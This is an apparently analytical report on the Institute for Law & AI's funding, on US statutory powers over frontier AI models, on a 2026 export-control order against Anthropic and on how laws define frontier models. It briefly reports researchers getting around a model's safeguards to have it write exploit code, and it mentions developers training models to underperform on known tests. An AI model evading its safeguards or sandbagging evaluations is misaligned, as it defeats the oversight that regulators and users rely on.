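Concern about reputation explains the new name better than it explains the focus on AI. Wariness of longtermism gave the project no reason to choose AI over pandemics, because lawyers can work on either without mentioning the far future. But the old name led people to ask whose priorities it meant, and answering meant explaining longtermism. The new name may also have made hiring easier. In 2022 the project's main bottleneck was finding senior legal researchers who already knew about longtermism or existential risk, and an institute for AI law could recruit from a much larger group.

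## Who has paid for the work

Most of the increase in LawAI's income in 2024 came from donors nobody has publicly named. The table below gives totals from the tax returns on ProPublica for 2020 to 2024 and, for 2025, the spending figure from LawAI's annual report.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 | $106,111 | $106,111 |
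| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 | $311,379 | $413,824 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 | $313,974 | $727,798 |
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | −$153,354 | $225,945 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | $5,797,521 | $6,023,466 |
| 2025 | – | about $5.1 million | – | – |

The $5.1 million is LawAI's own figure, because ProPublica had no LawAI tax return for 2025 as of February 2026. With the usual extension, LawAI could file one as late as November.

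### Income and spending

In 2024 LawAI spent about a quarter of what it received. The $6.0 million it held at the end of that year would have lasted about 14 months at the 2025 rate of spending. Staff costs made up 71% of the 2025 budget, or about $3.6 million, more than the organisation spent in total from 2020 to 2023. Winter, who took no pay in 2020 or 2021, earned $192,500 in 2024. LawAI planned to expand its staff by half in each of the next two years. If spending grew at the same rate, it would need about $7.7 million in 2026 and $11.5 million in 2027, the latter slightly more than its total revenue from 2020 to 2024.

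The project wanted to raise at least $1.1 million in 2023 and fell short. Its net assets dropped by about $502,000 that year, but its deficit was only $153,000, and the summary figures do not explain the difference of almost $350,000. The project may have returned or written off a grant. Its largest known donor, the FTX Future Fund, had collapsed, and some of the fund's other grantees were trying to repay money before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). But an accounting correction would produce the same gap.

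Fees made up a small part of the income. In its annual report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project said it was discussing paid research, mainly for organisations concerned with AI risk. Tax returns show fee income of $92,650 in 2023, about 10% of revenue, and $151,273 in 2024, about 2%. LawAI says it consults for governments, academia and industry, but the returns give only total fees. These sums would not give a client much influence over the organisation, but it would be useful to know whether any clients were AI companies, since LawAI also advises legislators on how to regulate such companies.

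### The donors with names

The Legal Priorities Project applied for 14 grants between late 2019 and the end of 2022. Funders approved ten in full and three in part, and had not yet decided on the remaining one. The project acknowledged that it had relied mainly on large grantmakers in effective altruism and said it wanted to avoid depending on one or a few donors.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the Legal Priorities Project $265,000 in 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) describes the process behind the grant. Six recommenders estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. Tallinn and a second funder decided how far to trust each recommender, and an app combined these judgments with the estimates. The process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those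 that everyone mildly likes, which suits unusual ideas such as longtermist legal research.

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the grantmaker Effective Altruism Funds, gave $135,000 in the same half-year for research staff and operations. It was the third-largest of the 27 grants in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) announcement. The fund had also awarded Nick Hollman about $24,000 in October 2020 for a project on AI in the judiciary, which he ran through the Legal Priorities Project, according to Longterm Wiki. He later wrote a paper with Winter on the alignment of AI judges. Because that grant named Hollman as the recipient, the Legal Priorities Project's revenue may understate what donors spent on its research.

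Open Philanthropy lists three grants totaling $279,000, or about 2.5% of the institute's revenue for 2020 to 2024. The largest was $170,000 in general support, which Open Philanthropy describes as being for work on existential risks from AI and biosecurity threats. Longterm Wiki dates it to June 2023. Another grant, of $75,000, funded the summer fellowship, and one of $34,000 funded research into where lawsuits in South Asia might do the most for AI safety, animal rights, pandemic prevention and similar causes. No later grant to LawAI is publicly known under either the funder's old name or its new one, Coefficient Giving.

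The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave $15,000 for research on the design of global governance institutions. This figure comes from *Legal Priorities Inc*, a profile that the grant-search company Grantable compiled from funders' tax returns. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are mostly entrepreneurs, lists LawAI in its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* but does not state an amount.

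The next table compares the known amounts with total revenue of $11.2 million from 2020 to 2024. It includes nearly $1.2 million from the FTX Future Fund, according to the EA Forum entry.

| Source | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | nearly $1.2 million | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | $279,000 | 2.5% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $265,000 | 2.4% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $135,000 | 1.2% |
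| Future of Life Institute | $15,000 | 0.1% |
| Fees | $243,923 | 2.2% |
| No known original donor | about $9.0 million | 81% |

### Donor-advised funds

Much of the money in the last row passed through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives money or shares to a host charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and can wait years before recommending a recipient. The host legally owns the gift and can refuse the recommendation, but it rarely does so when the recipient is an ordinary charity. The host's tax return lists each recipient and amount but not the donor who recommended the grant. The public copy of the recipient's return omits contributors' names, so readers of these returns can trace the money only as far as the host.

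LawAI's main host is National Philanthropic Trust, which describes itself in *The 2024 Annual Report* as the largest independent public charity managing such funds. It served more than 15,000 individual donors in the year to June 2023, according to Cause IQ's *National Philanthropic Trust*. Grantable lists its gifts to LawAI's legal entity as $34,000 in 2023 and $4,974,689 in 2024. Vanguard Charitable, another host, gave $245,000. Together the two hosts supplied 47% of revenue from 2020 to 2024.

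The trust's financial year ends in June. GrantWatch's *National Philanthropic Trust* reports 18,583 grants to American organisations in the year to June 2024, and Grantable's *National Philanthropic Trust* gives the same number under "2024". The large payment therefore left the trust between July 2023 and June 2024. LawAI reported only $870,664 in donations for all of 2023, so at least $4.1 million must have arrived in the first half of 2024, at about the time the organisation took its new name.

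The payment may also combine several gifts. A charity enters one total per recipient on this part of the form, and the trust had made about 107,000 separate grants in the previous year. $4,974,689 would be a strange amount for one person to choose, though it could also come from a sale of donated shares.

The smaller payment, of $34,000, probably came from Open Philanthropy by way of the trust. It is exactly the amount Open Philanthropy gave for the South Asian litigation research, and the timing fits. By May 2023 the Legal Priorities Project was describing Kaustubh Chaturvedi, a former colleague or programme participant, as an Open Philanthropy grantee who studied litigation strategies in South and Southeast Asia. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, donor-advised funds are also among the entities that most often pay the grants it recommends. The much larger sum could have come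 by the same route.

Vanguard Charitable's $245,000 equals the total of the other two Open Philanthropy grants, $170,000 and $75,000. But this second match is a coincidence unless Open Philanthropy supported the fellowship twice, because Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, reported that it had itself paid $75,000 for the fellowship.

Other evidence also weighs against tracing the $5.0 million to Open Philanthropy. It publishes large grants to similar groups, so omitting this one would be odd. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists one such grant, of $11.5 million to a think tank in 2025. The Good Ventures Foundation also answered "No" on its *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 when asked whether it had paid into a donor-advised fund that it or its insiders advised. This is weaker evidence, because Moskovitz and Tuna could have paid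 into a fund personally and the large payment came a year later.

It is also possible that Open Philanthropy gave the advice and another funder gave the money. Open Philanthropy reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it began supporting other funders on a large scale in 2024. A later call for AI safety proposals, copied on Granted AI, mentions more than 20 other philanthropists who might fund projects that Open Philanthropy recommends.

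Describing LawAI as "Open Philanthropy-funded" is accurate but easy to misread. If all three listed grants arrived in 2023, they made up 29% of that year's revenue, and the label fitted well. Open Philanthropy's documented share of revenue from 2020 to 2024 is 2.5%, less than a quarter of what the FTX Future Fund gave. That share would rise to 47% if Open Philanthropy was responsible for the trust's entire 2024 payment. On present evidence, it is safer to say that Open Philanthropy has supported LawAI and that most of LawAI's money comes from donors the public cannot identify.

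### The funding network and LawAI's independence

There is no sign that funders have told LawAI what to conclude. It is harder to rule out that they influence which questions it studies through their choice of whom to support. Funders who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI support lawyers who share that fear, those lawyers hire and train others, and questions that interest none of them get little attention. LawAI's 2025 report features 12 publications from its US and Legal Frontiers teams. Judging by their titles, none is mainly about algorithmic discrimination, copyright or employment, although many other lawyers who work on AI focus on these subjects.

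The funders also overlap. Oliver Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund when it announced its grant to the project, and one of the recommenders in the round that led to Tallinn's grant. In that round Tallinn also gave $675,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund and $253,000 for AI governance research by Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager, who joined LawAI's board three years later. Ketan Ramakrishnan was on the four-person team that introduced the Future Fund in 2022, and later co-wrote LawAI's main article on law-following AI. These connections make several grants from this network weaker evidence of the work's value than the same number from unconnected funders would be. They are not improper, because in a small field the people who know enough to judge the work tend to know the people doing it.

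Open Philanthropy has also funded AI law elsewhere. According to Open Philanthropy, it recommended $846,265 for the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which builds up the academic field of AI law. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law* records a $1.5 million grant to that school in 2017, and Longterm Wiki's *Hebrew University of Jerusalem* (2026) lists $2.7 million for an AI governance lab in 2025. These three grants total $5.1 million, about 18 times what Open Philanthropy is known to have given LawAI. This wider support has probably influenced which questions AI lawyers ask more than its grants to LawAI have.

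In LawAI's defence, its founders were longtermists before any of these funders paid them. Winter, for example, already cared about extinction before Tallinn funded the work. But other lawyers also had ideas for research groups in 2020, and funding helped determine which of those ideas grew into organisations with about thirty staff.

LawAI says that donations help it remain "independent of commercial or political influences". This claim does not cover the influence of philanthropists. Independence from commercial influence is plausible, as no AI company appears among the known donors, but it is not complete, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. LawAI's reserves also give it some protection, because a donor who disliked a paper could not have closed the organisation within a few months by withdrawing funding.

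LawAI's *Support Us* page refers prospective donors who want an outside opinion to Founders Pledge's profile, *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, which recommends the organisation for its rigorous research and practical advice. However, Founders Pledge is itself a funder, and its profile opens with a description that matches the one on LawAI's page almost word for word, so one organisation evidently borrowed from the other or both used the same draft.

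LawAI could answer much of the criticism by naming its donors. In 2023 the Legal Priorities Project offered major donors a private version of its annual report with confidential updates. In its 2025 report, LawAI thanks a "diverse group" of supporters without naming any. Some donors have good reasons to want privacy, but when LawAI advises a legislature on a disputed bill, legislators have a fair interest in knowing who provides more than, say, a tenth of LawAI's budget.

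## What existing US statutes allow the government to do about frontier models

In July 2024 LawAI opened its working paper series with *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a long memo by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024). They asked whether the US government could use existing statutes to track and license the hardware for frontier models, track and license their training, and license their release. Charlie Bullock was the lead author, and Winter, Arnold and Maas were among the others.

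A full system of this kind would need new legislation, and the authors thought that presidents should hardly ever create one without Congress. The paper covers the parts that officials might assemble from powers Congress granted for other purposes, such as arms production and consumer protection.

The memo lists 15 powers in rough order of usefulness and estimates how likely officials are to use each one, mostly in phrases such as "reasonably likely" rather than percentages. It gives no odds of a power surviving a lawsuit, because too much would depend on how officials used it. The list was meant to be exhaustive and deliberately includes some far-fetched options, so it will probably contain whatever power officials end up choosing. The accuracy of the estimates is therefore a better test of the memo than the contents of the list.

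Suppose an American company is a month away from releasing a model that federal testers think would help people make biological weapons, and the company refuses to delay. It could host the model on its own computers and let customers send prompts through an app or an API (a connection for other software), or it could post the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download and run.

### The Defense Production Act

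Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to steer industry towards military needs. It has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Three of the original seven titles remain.

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly used this power to survey industries that matter to defence, and it last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994. In October 2023 President Biden used the power in a new way. Under Executive Order 14110, companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models with potential for serious misuse, had to report on their training runs, on who held the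 weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. According to its social media posts, Commerce was requiring these reports by late January 2024, but it had published almost nothing else about them.

In the example, § 705 would get officials the company's test results, which they would need as evidence for any further step, but it would not delay the release. A company that did not want to answer could point out that earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas Biden's order required reports indefinitely. It could also quote President George H. W. Bush, who warned in 1992 that using § 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

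Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists attacked Biden's order on broader grounds. They argued that the Act is about production rather than restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues considered both arguments legally dubious, but conceded that the order was aggressive by historical standards and raised troubling questions of executive overreach. The production argument also fits § 705 poorly, because filling in a questionnaire does not restrict what a company can build or sell.

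Under § 708, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies, which gives them a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement. Rival developers could agree, for instance, to pause whenever one of them finds a dangerous capability. O'Keefe had earlier looked for similar protection in the law on professional standards, but § 708 would be safer for the companies because the defence is in the statute. It would help a company that wanted to pause but feared that its competitors would not, though the government could not use it to compel a company that refused.

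Title I, the only part of the Act that might force a delay, contains two powers. The priorities power lets agencies rate a contract DX or DO, and the supplier must fill DX contracts first, then DO contracts, then unrated work. The allocations power lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" as national defence requires. Bullock and colleagues describe how officials might use these powers to build a partial licensing scheme. Officials could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met BIS's safety requirements, or order developers that didn't to put different work first.

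In the example, officials might give government work priority over the launch in using the company's computers. This could delay a hosted model, which takes a lot of computing power to serve, but it would do little to stop the company from posting the weights. A court challenge would also have a good chance of succeeding. The government has not used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War, and during the Covid-19 pandemic agencies used the priorities power to increase production of masks and ventilators. A judge would have to accept that a power to speed up production is also a power to hold it back, and the objection that failed against § 705 is strong here.

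The memo's summary table rates the use of Title I as "reasonably likely", but its text calls a licensing scheme under Title I unlikely. Both can be right if the table refers to milder uses, such as giving the government priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. Title III, which funds industrial capacity, got the same rating. The government could attach safety conditions to Title III subsidies, but they would apply only to companies that choose to take the money.

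### Export controls

The authors were most confident about export controls, which officials were already using for AI chips and were "likely" to use further. The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS lists more than 3,000 items that need a licence for export to some or all countries. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, this may also count as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export".

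BIS can also control exports by their purpose. An exporter needs a licence to export almost anything if it knows, or has reason to suspect, that the item will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Separate rules govern the conduct of "US persons", including companies, who may not "support" such weapons programmes or the military intelligence services of certain countries without a licence. Support includes any contract or service that the US person knows may assist those programmes or agencies.

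The quickest instrument is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that some activity now needs a licence because of the risk of a prohibited use. The requirement applies immediately, with no draft rule or public comments. BIS sent Nvidia such a letter on 26 August 2022 about selling certain chips to China and Russia. BIS can also act quickly through general rules. It set limits on chips that October, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within them. The following year, BIS banned the redesigned chips through a rule that took effect within days.

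The regulations generally do not apply to published software, meaning software that the owner makes available to the public without restricting its further distribution. This exemption protects university research and open-source programming, and it has kept BIS from conflicting with the First Amendment. But it also gives BIS the most control over proprietary models that never leave the company's computers and the least over weights that anyone can download, even though nobody can undo their release.

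In the example, BIS could send a letter the same afternoon. If the company planned to post the weights, it would argue that the letter was a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which courts very rarely allow. Courts struck down export rules on encryption software for this reason in the 1990s. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government might do better with weights, because weights only instruct a computer and humans can't read them. The government could also use the rules on US persons, which regulate helping a weapons programme rather than the code. But officials would then have to link the release to such a programme, and a company that releases a model to everybody usually isn't supplying any particular one.

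### Emergency powers, federal contracts and consumer protection

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared a national emergency can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The emergency must arise at least in substantial part abroad. The Act was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies in the memo's count. Biden relied on it for a different part of Executive Order 14110, which told Commerce to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a model for cyberattacks.

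In the example, the president could forbid the company to sell subscriptions abroad until the model passed safety tests, but could not restrict sales to Americans. The company could also invoke the Act's exception for "informational materials", though it is unsettled whether model weights qualify.

The government could also use federal contracts, which would be less confrontational. The Procurement Act lets the president set terms for contractors if the terms have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing, a test that courts have applied leniently. The government could add a clause to its standard contract rules forbidding contractors from releasing a sufficiently advanced model before a safety review. Doing the same through grants is harder, because the power to attach conditions to them belongs mainly to Congress. The company in the example might have no federal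 contracts or might give them up, and a month is probably too short to rewrite the rules.

The paper suggests closing the first gap by also barring contractors from doing business with developers that refuse a review. It calls this novel and aggressive but says it would likely hold up in court. That seems optimistic, because a condition is harder to defend as a rule about purchasing the further it reaches beyond what the government buys.

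The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Because likely injury is enough, the commission can act before anyone is hurt. It might proceed as it did in its data security cases, where it sued companies for failing to protect customers' data, and most of them settled and agreed to better practices and outside audits. In several cases, companies also had to delete models built with illegally collected data.

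Following this pattern, the commission could argue that releasing the model in the example without the usual safety precautions would be unfair. The company could reply that the victims of a biological weapon are not consumers of its product in any ordinary sense. Commentators have called the law an "awkward tool" for such risks, and Bullock and colleagues thought the commission was unlikely to use it for licensing. They thought the commission was more likely to use § 6(b) of its statute, which lets it make companies hand over confidential information for a study without accusing them of anything.

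The remaining powers are weaker still.

| Power | How officials might use it | Main obstacle | Estimated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, § 606(c) | Close or seize "devices", perhaps including data centres, in a national emergency | No president has ever used it, and it may not cover AI systems | Unlikely |
| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | Review foreign investment in AI and chip companies | Covers only deals with foreign investors | Unlikely directly, but could help |
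| Atomic Energy Act | Require permits for models that could produce secret nuclear weapons data | First Amendment; hard to show in advance that the developer had reason to expect harm | Somewhat unlikely without a new law |
| Copyright law | A court could bar training on copyrighted works and so halt large training runs | Congress would probably step in | Unlikely directly, but could help |
| Antitrust law | Tell developers which safety agreements would not lead to prosecution | Developers must want to cooperate | Unlikely directly, but could help |
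| Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Sue to stop a release that would assist weapons makers | The developer must act "knowingly", and there is no precedent | Unlikely |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Require safeguards on models that help people obtain dangerous pathogens | Courts would probably find that the health department had exceeded its powers | Unlikely |

The weapons statutes have one advantage in the example, which is that the government could ask a judge directly for an injunction. But the prosecutions under them have dealt with people who had, or seemed to have, actual weapons or agents. The company would also say that it meant to help biologists, and the government would have trouble proving that the company knew otherwise.

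In June 2024, a month before the memo, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the legal group Governing for Impact published their own survey of existing powers. It mainly covered the use of AI in areas such as work, housing, education and finance. Agencies in those areas have clearer legal authority because they already regulate the employers, landlords and lenders that use AI. No agency regulates frontier developers as an industry, so LawAI had to consider how far powers meant for other purposes could apply to them. That question has also mattered more in court since 2024, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

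### The end of Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. This ended the reporting duty under § 705 of the Defense Production Act before any court had ruled on the objections. Bullock and colleagues had described that section as already in use and "reasonably likely" to see further use. The duty ended because of a change of president, with no change to the statute. How officials will use a discretionary power depends largely on who they are, but the memo gives only one estimate for each power, although an election was four months away at the time.

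Congress had last renewed the Act until September 2025. Title I, Title III and § 705 remain usable after that date only if Congress has extended them, but § 708, on voluntary agreements, is exempt from the time limit. If officials could not rely on § 705 to get test results from a developer, the Federal Trade Commission could still seek them under § 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. That power has no expiry date, but the commission has little experience of national security.

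### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company an "is informed" letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

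The government acted after researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company also told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

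As authority, Lutnick cited § 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited § 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

In a memo two years earlier, Bullock and colleagues had asked whether BIS could inform a developer that its model was dangerous and forbid a public release. Lutnick did almost exactly that, though because of hacking rather than biological weapons. They had correctly identified the agency, the regulations and the type of letter, but they expected the main legal problem to be the First Amendment. Most of the lawyers who examined the order instead asked the more basic question of whether a person who uses a hosted model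 has received an export at all.

### Is using a model an export?

What existing statutes allow depends on what the government is controlling. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote before the letter became public and considered the authority at least plausible on its face.

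The models' weights fit the regulations best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards. Some of the models' answers might also qualify, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack could arguably meet that definition. However, Lutnick's letter was about the models rather than their answers, and it named no controlled item that the models would help someone build.

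Only a control on access would explain the whole order, but this reading has the least support in the regulations. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that BIS stated in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS gave similar advice about remote access to software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

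Commerce's best reply is that access to a model can leak part of what its weights contain. In a technique called distillation, a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, poses a similar risk, because a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code anyway, so the challengers have the better argument on the text of the regulations.

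The essay's other defence for Anthropic, the exemption for published software, is less convincing. The exemption is for material that people may freely redistribute, and although anyone could use Fable 5, nobody outside the company could copy it or pass it on. A developer that publishes its weights would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

The order also covered every foreign person in the world, whereas the military intelligence provision behind it applies only to particular countries. "Is informed" letters usually concern dealings with specific parties, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

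Commerce might have had a stronger case under the rules on US persons, which cover services, because officials would not have had to show that using a model is an export. But those rules would have justified only a ban on helping prohibited users and countries, so Anthropic could have kept serving Canadians. Sanctions under the emergency powers act were another possibility, since the Treasury already uses that act to restrict some cloud services to Russia. Commerce would have had no part in those sanctions, and the government would have had to deal with the act's exception for informational materials.

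Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in § 4817 before he treated the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other developers' models had the same capabilities. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. If a court read § 4817 as the four members apparently did, the order could fail on procedure alone.

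### Reactions from LawAI and others

Bullock had read Lutnick's letter before it became public, which suggests that he has good contacts among the people involved. In the X post *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*, Bullock (2026) described the letter as "mostly a bunch of legalese" with references to export control laws. That description is not an opinion on whether the order was lawful.

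Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Legal Priorities Project fellow and winner of its writing competition, was more critical. He had since worked as a senior policy adviser at the Commerce Department and moved to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, he wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If he was right, Anthropic could have kept both models online for ordinary users and applied the licence requirement only to people with access to the weights. But few companies would risk that with 90 minutes to decide and penalties for being wrong.

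Others objected to how the government had used its power, whatever the statutes allowed. A commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the lack of known facts troubling for the rule of law and criticised the government for making such an important decision without a visible, reasoned process. It urged Congress to pass a framework for AI. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to set standards and a defined procedure if the government was going to switch models on and off. LawAI's authors had taken much the same view in 2024, writing that a licensing system should normally come from Congress. People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI can agree on this, because Congress could write either a narrow law or a broad one.

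The existing regulations offer a more orderly option. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features of a model that concern it, it could publish a control in a temporary category of its control list, so that all developers would know in advance which models were covered. BIS came close to a general rule in January 2025, when the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule. BIS therefore had no general standard to apply when it decided a year later that a particular model was dangerous.

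### How the restrictions ended, and the request to OpenAI

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations on an approved list, which included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick also wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after the public had been without Fable 5 for 18 days.

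In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government expanded access to its most advanced models before release, quick warnings of serious safeguard failures, and computing power for government research. No statute in LawAI's memo clearly entitles officials to demand all of this. They got it partly through a licence requirement that might well have failed in court. The withdrawal came only a week after Legion LegalTech sued and probably left the judge with little to decide, so the government can make the same argument about access next time.

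OpenAI's case involved even less law. On the day Lutnick relaxed the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who they were. The announcement cited no statute. The administration was to approve customers case by case, according to press reports in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for the government and developers to work together on new models. OpenAI said it was helping to develop the details, but it objected to making this kind of process the long-term default.

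OpenAI said it considered a limited release the best route to a wide one within weeks. It had also just seen a competitor lose its two newest models for two weeks, which would make a request more persuasive. LawAI had considered voluntary agreements under § 708 of the Defense Production Act, but a survey of statutes would not normally cover this sort of pressure. Such pressure is also difficult to challenge in court, because a company that has agreed to wait has no order to contest, and a customer who sued would have to show that the request was really a command.

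The officials in the example would therefore probably begin by asking the company to wait, and send it an "is informed" letter if it refused. Judging by what happened in June 2026, either step could hold back a hosted model for a few weeks. A company determined to post its weights would be harder to stop. It could rely on the exemption for published software and on the First Amendment, and a licence requirement would not recover weights that people had already downloaded.

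## Definitions, compute thresholds and model bill text

Howard Lutnick could name Anthropic's newest models in his letter when he restricted them in June 2026, but legislators have to describe the models they want to cover before anyone has built them, in words that will still apply years later. American export controls on supercomputers show how such definitions can fail. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

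*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) presents this story as a warning to people who draft AI laws. LawAI's other main work on the subject, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), is a law journal article that defends using training compute as a first filter.

### What a law can measure

The table shows the main choices, each with a measure that used it.

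| Trigger | Example | What it misses | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Models that do more with less computation | The Commerce Department |
| Capability | "High-impact capabilities", in the EU AI Act | Abilities that tests fail to reveal, and dangers that arise during training | The European Commission, which can also designate single models |
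| Training cost | More than $100 million, in the final version of California's SB 1047 | Powerful models that have become cheap to train | Only the legislature |
| Developer size | Yearly revenue above $500 million, in California's SB 53 | Small companies with dangerous models | Only the legislature |

Pistillo and colleagues prefer to start with compute because a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can check it afterwards. Capability is closer to what legislators care about, and it doesn't go out of date when training methods improve. But nobody can measure it reliably until the model exists, there is no standard test, and a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test. The EU AI Act uses both measures. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate a model below that number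 if it is just as capable.

When a law combines triggers, the choice between "and" and "or" can change which models it covers over time. The version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models, that the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* models likely to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model from 2024. It would have covered more models as training methods improved. The final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *and* at a cost of more than $100 million, so it would have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper. For example, if a training run cost $150 million one year and prices then halved, the same run would cost $75 million and fall outside the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

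Bullock and colleagues also discuss a less familiar trigger based on how well regulators understand a model. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats chemicals this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and anything not on it counts as new and needs a licence. A similar AI law would cover unfamiliar models and stop covering them once regulators knew what they could do. This trigger comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "frontier", but an official would have to decide when a model had become familiar, and there is no obvious test for that.

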